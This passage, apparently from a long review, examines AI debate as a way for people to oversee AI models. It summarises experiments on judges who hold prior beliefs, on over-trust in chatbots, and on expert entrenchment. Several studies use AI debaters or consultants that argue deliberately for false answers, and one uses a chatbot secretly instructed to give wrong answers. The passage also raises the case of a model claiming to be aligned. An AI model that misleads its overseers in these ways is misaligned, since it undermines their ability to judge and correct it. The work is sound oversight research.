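False information can also continue to affect related attitudes after a correction, according to research cited by Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022). They also cite corrections about COVID-19 vaccines that made people's beliefs more accurate without making them more willing to be vaccinated.

Refuted claims could decide a debate even if each keeps only a small influence on the judge. Suppose the clerk starts with an even chance that the bridge is too weak, and the honest debater's evidence that it is has a likelihood ratio of 2. The dishonest debater makes five claims, and the honest debater refutes all of them. If the clerk discarded the refuted claims completely, the clerk would end up 67% confident that the bridge is too weak. But if each claim still multiplies the odds of "safe" by 1.2, together they multiply them by about 2.5, and the clerk ends up at 45% and votes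 for the false answer.

Nobody has shown that debate judges behave like this. If they punish obvious lies, as Michael and colleagues' judges usually did, each exposed lie leaves the liar worse off rather than slightly better off. The danger seems greater with claims that are wrong but not obviously dishonest, because the judge may discard the claim without trusting the debater any less.

The explanation based on complete accounts suggests that an honest debater should say what did happen as well as what didn't. If the debater says only that the contractor's invoice is irrelevant, the clerk is left wondering why it exists. The debater can resolve this by explaining that the invoice is for repairs to the south pier. Nyhan lists corrections that supply an alternative cause among the formats that make beliefs more accurate.

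### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Most experiments on corrections show people a paragraph or two. A debate can be longer and address the judge's own reasons, so it might persuade even committed believers. The closest test so far is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it in their own words and give the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. A comparison group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

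Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later, which is unusually long for a change of belief after one short conversation. The model was contradicting something participants had volunteered as their own belief, so the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people with strong views hold them more firmly when challenged.

Yet only about a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. If we treat the scale as a probability, a 20% fall takes someone from 85% confidence in the false theory to 68%. The conversation had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, but changing that person's verdict would have taken a ratio above 5.7. The fall is strikingly large for a study of persuasion, but a judge who moved this much in a single debate would still choose the false answer. A second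 batch of evidence with the same effect would bring the person down to 44%, so the length of the debate could decide the result for judges like these.

Two follow-ups help to explain what moved people. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions, and the conversations stopped working when the model was not allowed to use facts and evidence. This suggests that the believers were responding to the content and not just to a patient listener. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had the model argue for conspiracy theories instead, and found that a skilful false case can also persuade people.

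In all of these conversations, the model was the only adviser. In a debate, the believer would also hear the case for the conspiracy theory, made by a debater at least as well prepared as the believer. Belief would presumably fall by less than 17 points, much as the campaign chairman's reply weakened the correction about crime.

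## AI debates judged by people with strong prior beliefs

If the psychological findings carry over to debates, judges who start with a false belief should move towards the better-supported answer, but many will probably still vote for the false one. Two experiments have recorded judges' opinions before and after an AI debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges based on their views on COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and about half the judges started with a false belief.

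### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

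Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after each session. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer. The models could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation for the false side. Judges couldn't read the pages, and GPT-4o had expanded the search snippets into longer passages. A citation was therefore much weaker evidence than the verified quotations in the debates about science fiction stories.

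Each condition produced 448 usable sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.2). One figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for the sceptics too, which is too low for a gap of that size in 437 sessions.

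Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helps people with mainstream beliefs most. The groups differed in how a lone consultant affected them. When the consultant argued for the false answer, mainstream judges ended up wrong in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%. When the consultant argued for the true answer, the groups did about equally well, with mainstream judges right in 86% of sessions and sceptics in 82%. The sceptics may have been warier of a confident consultant, which would have helped them when the consultant argued for the false answer. The difference between the groups may also be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant in a model that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same judge (p = 0.13).

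### Confident judges gained almost nothing

Rahman and colleagues also sorted the sessions by how confident judges were at the start. The table shows the percentage of initially right judges who switched to the wrong verdict (*harmful reversals*) and the percentage of initially wrong judges who switched to the right one (*beneficial reversals*).

| Initial confidence | Harmful, debate | Harmful, consultancy | Beneficial, debate | Beneficial, consultancy |
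|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 11.8 | 40.7 | 61.5 | 53.6 |
| Moderate (40–70) | 20.2 | 35.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 |
| Strong (70–100) | 13.1 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 41.9 |

Debate led to significantly fewer harmful reversals than consultancy at all three levels of confidence. The differences in beneficial reversals were not statistically significant, including the one in the bottom row, where consultancy corrected more of the confident judges who were wrong (p = 0.29).

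Converting the rates back into numbers of verdicts shows that almost all of debate's seven-point gain came from sessions where judges had low or moderate confidence. Correct verdicts rose from 34 to 46 out of 60 in the low-confidence group and from 89 to 106 out of 159 in the moderate group. In the strong-confidence group, which made up half of all the debates, they rose only from 160 to 162 out of 229, because debate corrected 23 judges but misled 21 others. We can therefore learn very little from the overall result about whether debate improves the verdicts of confident judges, who mattered most for this experiment.

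Beneficial reversals fell from 62% to 33%, which fits the prediction that judges who are confident but wrong change their minds least, although impartial judges would show the same pattern.

Debate slightly improved judges' calibration, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies, in which judges heard from a single adviser. Judges were therefore worse calibrated after consultancies than if they had always answered 50%. Debate judges were right 70% of the time, so they would have scored 0.21, better than their actual score, by always answering 70%. The way judges used the confidence scale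 may explain some of this gap. A judge who enters 20 to mean "not very sure" is scored as expecting to be wrong, but judges who started with low confidence were right more often than not.

### Practised judges and repeated verdicts

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a flaw unrelated to beliefs. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then kept 51 for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with practice, which could account for some of the ten-point gap.

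Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% during the debates, and this gain doesn't depend on that comparison. More random answering can't explain it either, because that would have moved accuracy towards 50%. Less careful judges may still gain less from debates.

Another weakness is that only 51 people judged the debates, averaging 8.8 debates each, and the published test of harmful reversals treats every session as though it came from a different person. If verdicts by the same judge tend to be alike, the true uncertainty is larger than the test implies. This probably doesn't overturn the main result. A simple test of the ten-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.002, and assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one judge's verdicts raises it only to about 0.015.

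The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was between 4 and 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage on climate was presumably much smaller.

### Debates about obscure technologies

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of repeated verdicts by having each person judge only once. They chose ten subjects, including quantum computers, images of black holes, and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each subject, they wrote one general question and ten narrower ones, each with a true answer and a false one. The general question about supersonic aircraft was whether anyone had built one that flew reliably. One of the narrower questions was about US policy in the 1970s. The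 true answer was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

The researchers called judges *grounded* if they chose the true general statement and *erroneous* if they chose the false one, and had roughly equal numbers of each judge the debates. Judges answered the narrower question, read a debate about it and answered again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. They wrote each turn simultaneously, in at most 100 words, and didn't know what the judge believed. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

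Of the 92 debate judges, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% after it, a significant gain (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 judges who questioned a single consultant instead, the share who were right went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points for the debate judges.

The gain is harder to interpret because the judges started below 50%. If the debates had been gibberish and some confused judges had picked again at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% towards 50%. The low start was probably also partly bad luck, since judges across all the human experiments averaged 48.5% before the debates. Random answers can't take a group past 50%, so they could explain at most about 9 of the 16 points gained. But the final accuracy isn't reliably above 50%, since 53 right answers out of 92 gives a p-value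 of about 0.18 by a simple test.

The pattern of reversals is better evidence that judges learned something. Only 4 of the 38 who started right switched, compared with 19 of the 54 who started wrong. If judges had picked again at random, both groups would have switched about equally often, and a difference this large would appear only once or twice in a hundred experiments.

The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker than the separate results suggest, because a significant gain in one condition and no significant gain in the other doesn't make the difference between them significant. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, and a direct test of that difference using the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.25. Debate looks better if we compare gains in accuracy, but partly because its judges started lower. A fairer method is to apply each condition's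 reversal rates to a group that starts at 50% accuracy. Debate would then end at 62% and consultancy at 49%, with a p-value of about 0.05. That difference is suggestive and agrees with the COVID-19 result, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

Even taken at face value, 57.6% accuracy is a weak signal. If these verdicts were used as training rewards, the debater with the false answer would have been rewarded 42% of the time. Erroneous judges improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they still chose the false answer more often than not. On a question where nearly everyone shares the misconception, training on such verdicts would teach a model to defend it. Carro and colleagues got higher accuracy by combining several judges' votes or by keeping only confident verdicts, but neither method might correct a misconception that the judges share.

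The format may explain some of the difference from the 84% and 88% accuracy that judges reached in debates about stories. These judges couldn't question the debaters and had no verified quotations, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide from the debaters' claims alone.

Some judges may also have been marked wrong because of the answer key. No subject experts checked the statements, and some are debatable. For instance, the key counts as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A judge who disagrees may just be using a stricter definition of an organ.

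### Little sign that corrections spread

A debate would be more valuable if it corrected the misconception behind a wrong answer as well as the answer itself. To test whether debates do this, Carro and colleagues gave another 89 judges a debate on one narrow question and then asked them a different question on the same subject. After the debate about the ban, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

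Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the new question afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the first figure, so the debate may have had no effect. Carro and colleagues point out that judges did about as well on the new question as other judges did on the question they had seen debated. But that comparison is uncertain by around 14 percentage points either way, so accuracy could have been much lower on the new question.

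Transfer was also easy in this test because the researchers had told the debaters to argue consistently from the general statement. The debate about the ban was therefore largely about whether supersonic aircraft existed, and anyone persuaded that they did had most of what they needed to answer the question about the accident. There would presumably be less transfer between less closely related questions.

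### What an opponent adds

The two experiments suggest that an opposing debater mainly protects judges who are already right. The reversal rates in this table are calculated from the published results.

| | COVID-19, consultancy | COVID-19, debate | Technologies, consultancy | Technologies, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started right, ended wrong | 31% (85 of 275) | 15% (43 of 283) | 44% (18 of 41) | 11% (4 of 38) |
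| Started wrong, ended right | 46% (79 of 173) | 45% (74 of 165) | 41% (16 of 39) | 35% (19 of 54) |

Debate greatly reduced harmful reversals in both experiments. In neither did it correct a larger share of the judges who started wrong.

The COVID-19 consultancies help explain why. A lying consultant who contradicted a judge with the right answer changed the verdict 51% of the time. In debates, where an honest opponent could reply, only 15% of such judges switched. But a lying opponent can also reply to an honest debater. An honest consultant who contradicted a judge with the wrong answer changed the verdict 75% of the time, while debate corrected only 45% of such judges. Since only half of all consultants are honest, judges who start with the wrong answer do about as well in consultancies as in debates.

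Debate's value therefore depends on how many judges start with the right answer. At the rates in the COVID-19 debates, accuracy rises only if fewer than about 75% of judges do. If 90% did, debate would reduce accuracy to 81%. The rates would probably differ on a question that most people already get right, because the false case would usually be less convincing. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that adding a debate can only help.

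The same figures are evidence against a general backfire effect. A consultancy with an honest adviser is the cleanest test, since nobody is defending the false answer. Among judges who were wrong and were contradicted by such an adviser, 72% of the sceptics and 78% of the mainstream judges changed to the right answer. In the debates, a measure that combines verdict and confidence moved towards the truth by about 15 points in both groups, much as Coppock's account of parallel persuasion would predict. Correction was incomplete, as psychological research also predicts. In each experiment's debates, more than half of the judges who started wrong were still wrong at the end.

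### AI judges with and without assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also gave the technology debates to AI judges, with very different results. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly without a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% without a debate to 78.9% after one, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .068). Consultancy reduced its accuracy by a similar amount. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate (p = .044), while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. For the other large models, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

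The large models judged these questions far more accurately than people did, both before and after debate, although people gained more from it. The models' advantage comes from facts in their training data, which wouldn't help with a question whose answer nobody has published.

To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers instructed models to judge from either the true or the false general view. This moved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy before debate to 91.4% with the true view and 13.1% with the false one. Debate then pushed it slightly further in each direction, to 93.4% and 8.1%. This looks like biased assimilation, but the model may have been following its instructions, which told it to answer from its assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the false view, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, so the effect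 varies a good deal between models.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human judges, including age, politics and views on COVID-19. These imitation judges were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a description and 70.1% for the human judges. They gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating in 66% of debates. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree in about 61%, and GPT-4o without a description agreed with the human judges in 68%. Anyone who wants a model to stand in for human judges would need to check that it makes the same mistakes they do, as well as reaching their average accuracy.

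### Whether the judges had an identity to defend

We can learn little from either experiment about beliefs that are central to a person's identity. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects because people would have weak priors, and judges' average confidence before the debates was only 58 out of 100. An "erroneous" judge in their experiment had usually guessed wrong about a topic like exascale computing and had no reason to mind being corrected.

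COVID-19 is a better candidate, and the sceptics' general views were contentious, but the judges voted on narrower claims, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, or whether talking produces droplets that float for eight to fourteen minutes. A sceptic would probably lose little by changing sides on either. Other claims were closer to the sceptics' general views, including one that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. Overall, though, the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges at the start, which would be surprising if they had based their answers on their general views.

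The judges' beliefs in the COVID-19 experiment also seem to have been much easier to give up than those of the conspiracy believers in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment. An honest consultant changed three quarters of the wrong verdicts it opposed, while only about a quarter of the conspiracy believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different measures and subjects.

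A stronger test would use some claims on which the sceptical outlook leads to the wrong answer and some on which the mainstream outlook does. If judges weigh evidence the same way on both kinds of claim, debate should correct equally confident sceptical and mainstream judges at similar rates, provided the evidence is equally strong. If identity matters, judges in each group should be harder to correct on the claims that threaten their own outlook.

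## When judges trust the AI too much

A judge can also revise their beliefs too much. Someone who believes an adviser is competent may accept the adviser's answer without weighing the reasons for it. In experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, lying consultants often fooled judges in this way.

Some trust in the AI is correct. Suppose the clerk has no idea whether the bridge is safe, and an AI system says that it is. If the system is right 75% of the time, for safe and unsafe bridges alike, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the clerk should move from 50% to 75%. Moving to 95% would be too far. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns against both blind deference and irrational scepticism, and proposes a "total evidence" account of when to defer. In log-odds terms, this would mean adding the AI system's answer to the clerk's other evidence instead of replacing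 that evidence.

### Discounting people and relying on machines

In a typical experiment on advice, people guess when a historical event happened, see another person's guess and then revise their own. They usually move less than halfway toward the other person's guess, although averaging two equally good guesses would be more accurate. A common explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

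People can trust machines too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to contrary information. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that mental load makes automation bias worse. Other research, summarised in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), suggests that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, but frequently prefer algorithms to human judgement on structured tasks.

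Shaw and Nave tested what happens when a chatbot is secretly unreliable. They gave 359 people seven questions that tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer. A well-known question of this type asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. The answer is second, not first. About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

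People working alone were right 46% of the time. Those with access to the chatbot were right 71% of the time when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the questions and then followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI system's answers *cognitive surrender*.

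The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Surrender also didn't lower accuracy on average in this experiment, since people with the chatbot were right about 51% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

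Money and feedback helped people reject bad advice. In a later experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the other group. But they were right only 46% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a question they answered without it. Overseers could pay debate judges the same way, but they couldn't give immediate feedback on questions whose answers nobody knows.

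### Arguments for both answers

Shaw and Nave's participants had to guess how reliable the chatbot was, but Recchia and colleagues told theirs that the model was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI chatbot model), and then gave another probability. Before questioning the model, half of them also read an argument by it for each answer, in effect a debate without replies.

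When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. The table shows how participants compared.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| Participants after questioning the model | 69% |
| Participants after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than if they had copied its direct answers (p = 0.003).

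Participants trusted the model too much on some questions and too little on others. Across both groups, they ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions (38%) that the model had answered wrongly, so they followed most of its mistakes. The published totals imply that they were right on about 82% of the questions it had answered correctly, so they also rejected some of its good answers.

The two arguments made participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on those it got right, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. On average, participants who only questioned the model moved towards its direct answer as if that answer had a likelihood ratio of about 5. For those who also read both arguments, the ratio was 2.9, close to the 3 that a bare answer from this model warrants.

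The arguments may mainly have lowered people's trust in the model. Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that the arguments made people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who read both arguments also gave slightly less accurate final probabilities, probably because the model is right 75% of the time, so high confidence in it is usually closer to the truth.

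Of the 72 participants who avoided the model's mistakes, 20 had received the right answer from the model during the conversation, and 40 had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. A model that lied consistently would be much harder to catch this way.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave another probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

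Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For an item that asked for a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list suggested looking up the two Lojban verbs that differed between the options. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Subject experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

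A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead of 4 to 6. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but we would expect this pattern if seeing GPT-4's answers moved the accuracy of both strong and weak researchers closer to its own.

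When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, participants became more confident in that answer after reading it, and their confidence rose further, on average, after they did their research. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right. The 39 participants in a second wave could earn $15 for each right answer, but research still increased their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers.

The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the participants' reasons. A common one was that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. As one participant put it, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

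Finding no mistake in an answer is evidence that the answer is correct, but how strong that evidence is depends on how good the search was. Suppose a clerk is 75% sure that an AI system's answer is correct, then looks for a mistake and finds none. If the search had only a 20% chance of catching an existing mistake, the clerk's confidence should rise to 79%. A clerk who wrongly thinks the chance was 80% will end up at 94%.

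An ideal reasoner will sometimes search, find nothing and become more confident in a wrong answer. But averaged over all the wrong answers, their log-odds for those answers should fall, because some searches will turn up strong evidence against them. The average rise in this experiment therefore suggests that participants updated their beliefs incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants may also have overestimated their ability to find mistakes in unfamiliar subjects.

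In a debate, the opponent does most of this searching. The judge then has to estimate how likely the opponent was to find a mistake if there was one, which may be just as hard. The experiment tested only simple kinds of help, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or stronger methods such as multi-round debates.

### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

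An earlier experiment gave more encouraging results for people working with unreliable AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot built by Anthropic. One test, MMLU, consists of exam questions on many subjects. The other used the QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit. Each test had four participants after the researchers excluded one from each group for doing much better than the others without help.

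| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants said it helped to ask for separate facts, restart the conversation and check whether the model's answers were consistent. If such questioning had produced the gains, it would be good evidence that people can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

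Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for the results on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a second set of conversations with a stronger model.

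The transcripts don't prove this. People presumably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. But the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people knew 43% of the answers and guessed at random on the others. With four options per question, they would score 57%, as the participants did. If they instead copied the model whenever they didn't know, and the model was as accurate on those questions as it was overall, they would score 76%, almost exactly the observed result.

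This advantage shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would reach 97%, only two points better than the model alone. If the model were already right on every question they could answer, they would add nothing. They would never have detected a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer.

The strategy doesn't explain the gains on the stories, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of messages. Participants couldn't have known the answers beforehand, but they could ask the model for a quotation and find it in the text. This looks more like real checking, which again depends on having a source that settles the question.

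### What a debate hides from the judge

If one AI system gives an answer, the system's reputation is evidence for that answer. In a debate between two equally capable copies of a model, that reputation supports both answers equally, so a judge can't choose between them by deferring to the AI and must look at the arguments.

The cue returns if the judge learns which answer the model gives when asked directly. If the model is right 75% of the time, its answer is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and at 95% the ratio is 19. When the model's answer is wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer has to outweigh this evidence as well as the opposing case.

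Whether the judge should use the cue depends on what the verdict is for. The clerk has a single decision to make and should use it, because it is good evidence. But in training, a judge who always sided with the model's own answer would reward the model's existing mistakes. An auditor relying on such a judge would find none of those mistakes.

Experimenters can hide the model's preference from the judge, but overseers can't always do so. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true. The judge already knows what the model would say, and may be inclined to believe the model after seeing it perform well elsewhere. They call this influence an *implicit consultancy effect*.

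In everyday use, people usually see one model's answer before they check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats this as a form of consultancy and offers a series of checks meant to limit the model's influence. The way a model presents its reasoning may strengthen that influence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that human-like qualities can make an AI system seem to have the abilities that would justify deferring to it.

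An opponent can make judges defer less to a model, even when the model chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges. When a model argued alone for the answer it had chosen, the judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern when people read arguments for both answers, except that those readers were no less accurate when the model was right.

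### Simply trusting the model

The usual comparison with consultancy makes deference look worse than it would be in practice, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, while a real model normally gives the answer it considers best. Kenton and colleagues say that this form of consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

A fair test of debate should therefore include a condition in which people accept the model's own answer. In Carro and colleagues' technology debates, the large models did far better on their own than the human judges did after a debate. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model answering on its own.

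As models improve, having people check their answers is less likely to raise average accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people were right on 82% of the questions the model got right and 38% of those it got wrong. At those rates, their judgement is more accurate than simply trusting the model only if the model is right less than about 68% of the time. The rates would presumably change with a different model, but any judge who sometimes rejects right answers faces a similar limit.

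Average accuracy is still a poor measure for an overseer who mainly worries about rare but serious mistakes. These participants caught more than a third of the model's errors, while an overseer who always trusted the model would catch none. Experimenters should report accuracy separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, so that overseers can decide how many correct answers to reject for each error they catch.

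## Whether experts revise their beliefs less readily

Overseers might catch more of a model's errors if they replaced lay judges with specialists. A structural engineer judging the bridge debate would know which documents matter, and wouldn't need Debater B to explain that an invoice for the south pier is irrelevant to the north one. But the engineer may have settled on a view of old bridges twenty years ago, and if no argument can change it, the debate won't improve their verdict.

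### Entrenchment and justified confidence

Psychologists have long suspected that people become less flexible as they gain expertise. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, attributes this to cognitive entrenchment, in which experts' schemas (the organised knowledge they use to make sense of their field) become very stable. Dane thinks experts may be able to avoid entrenchment, because it also depends on their working environment and where they direct their attention.

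For a debate judge, *entrenchment* is being less ready to revise beliefs in a field the judge knows well. It is easy to confuse with justified confidence. Suppose an engineer has good grounds for being 95% sure that a bridge is safe, while a clerk is only 50% sure. Both read an inspection report whose findings are four times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe. The clerk should drop to 20% and the engineer to 83%. TheSE changes are 30 points and 12 points, but both people gave the report the same weight. An entrenched engineer who gave it half its proper weight, measured in log odds, would drop only to about 90%.

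Experts have also heard most of the arguments before. If the engineer already took an argument into account in reaching 95%, hearing it again shouldn't move them, even though it is new to the clerk. We can therefore treat a small change of mind as evidence of entrenchment only if we know how much the new evidence should have moved that person.

This makes a well-known study of scientists hard to interpret. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with them published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

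The researchers counted papers and didn't measure what anyone believed, so their results don't show that the stars refused to accept new ideas. Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected a hostile reception, or because the star's allies had influence over journals and grants. A star who would have accepted a good argument could still have discouraged people from making it. Debate offers some protection against this kind of gatekeeping, because its rules give the opposing side a turn to speak whatever the judge's reputation.

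Chess allows a cleaner test, because the better move is known. *Inflexibility of Experts* examines whether strong players can resist *Einstellung*, the tendency to settle on a familiar solution even when a better one is available. A familiar solution stopped experts from finding the better one, but the most expert players were the least susceptible. At least in chess, more knowledge can come with less rigidity. A debate judge also has an easier job than these players, because the opposing debater can point out the better answer.

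### How political experts explained their failures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a way to measure how much weight experts give to evidence. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally. Specialists forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as informed outsiders, and simple rules such as extrapolating a trend were more accurate than either group.

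In part of the study, Tetlock asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. The ratio of the two estimates is the expert's own likelihood ratio. When events went against their view, experts lowered their confidence by much less than these ratios implied they should.

Some experts whose forecasts failed said that the outcome they predicted had almost happened, or would happen yet. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, or decided that politics was too unpredictable for one failure to mean much. Any of these explanations can be true, and an event with a 20% chance does sometimes happen. But experts whose forecasts came true seldom said they had nearly been wrong. Making such excuses only after failures has the same effect as giving less weight to unwelcome evidence.

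The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, resisted revising their beliefs the most. Foxes, who combine many ideas and don't fully trust any of them, forecast better and revised their beliefs more. So style of thinking seems to have mattered more than depth of knowledge.

In a debate, an expert judge wouldn't have to invent the excuses, because the debater defending the judge's favoured answer would supply them. But the opposing debater could attack them.

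### Forecasters who take small steps

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Its forecasters were mostly educated volunteers, who could change their probabilities at any time until a question was settled. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 515 of them revised their forecasts on 481 questions about world events.

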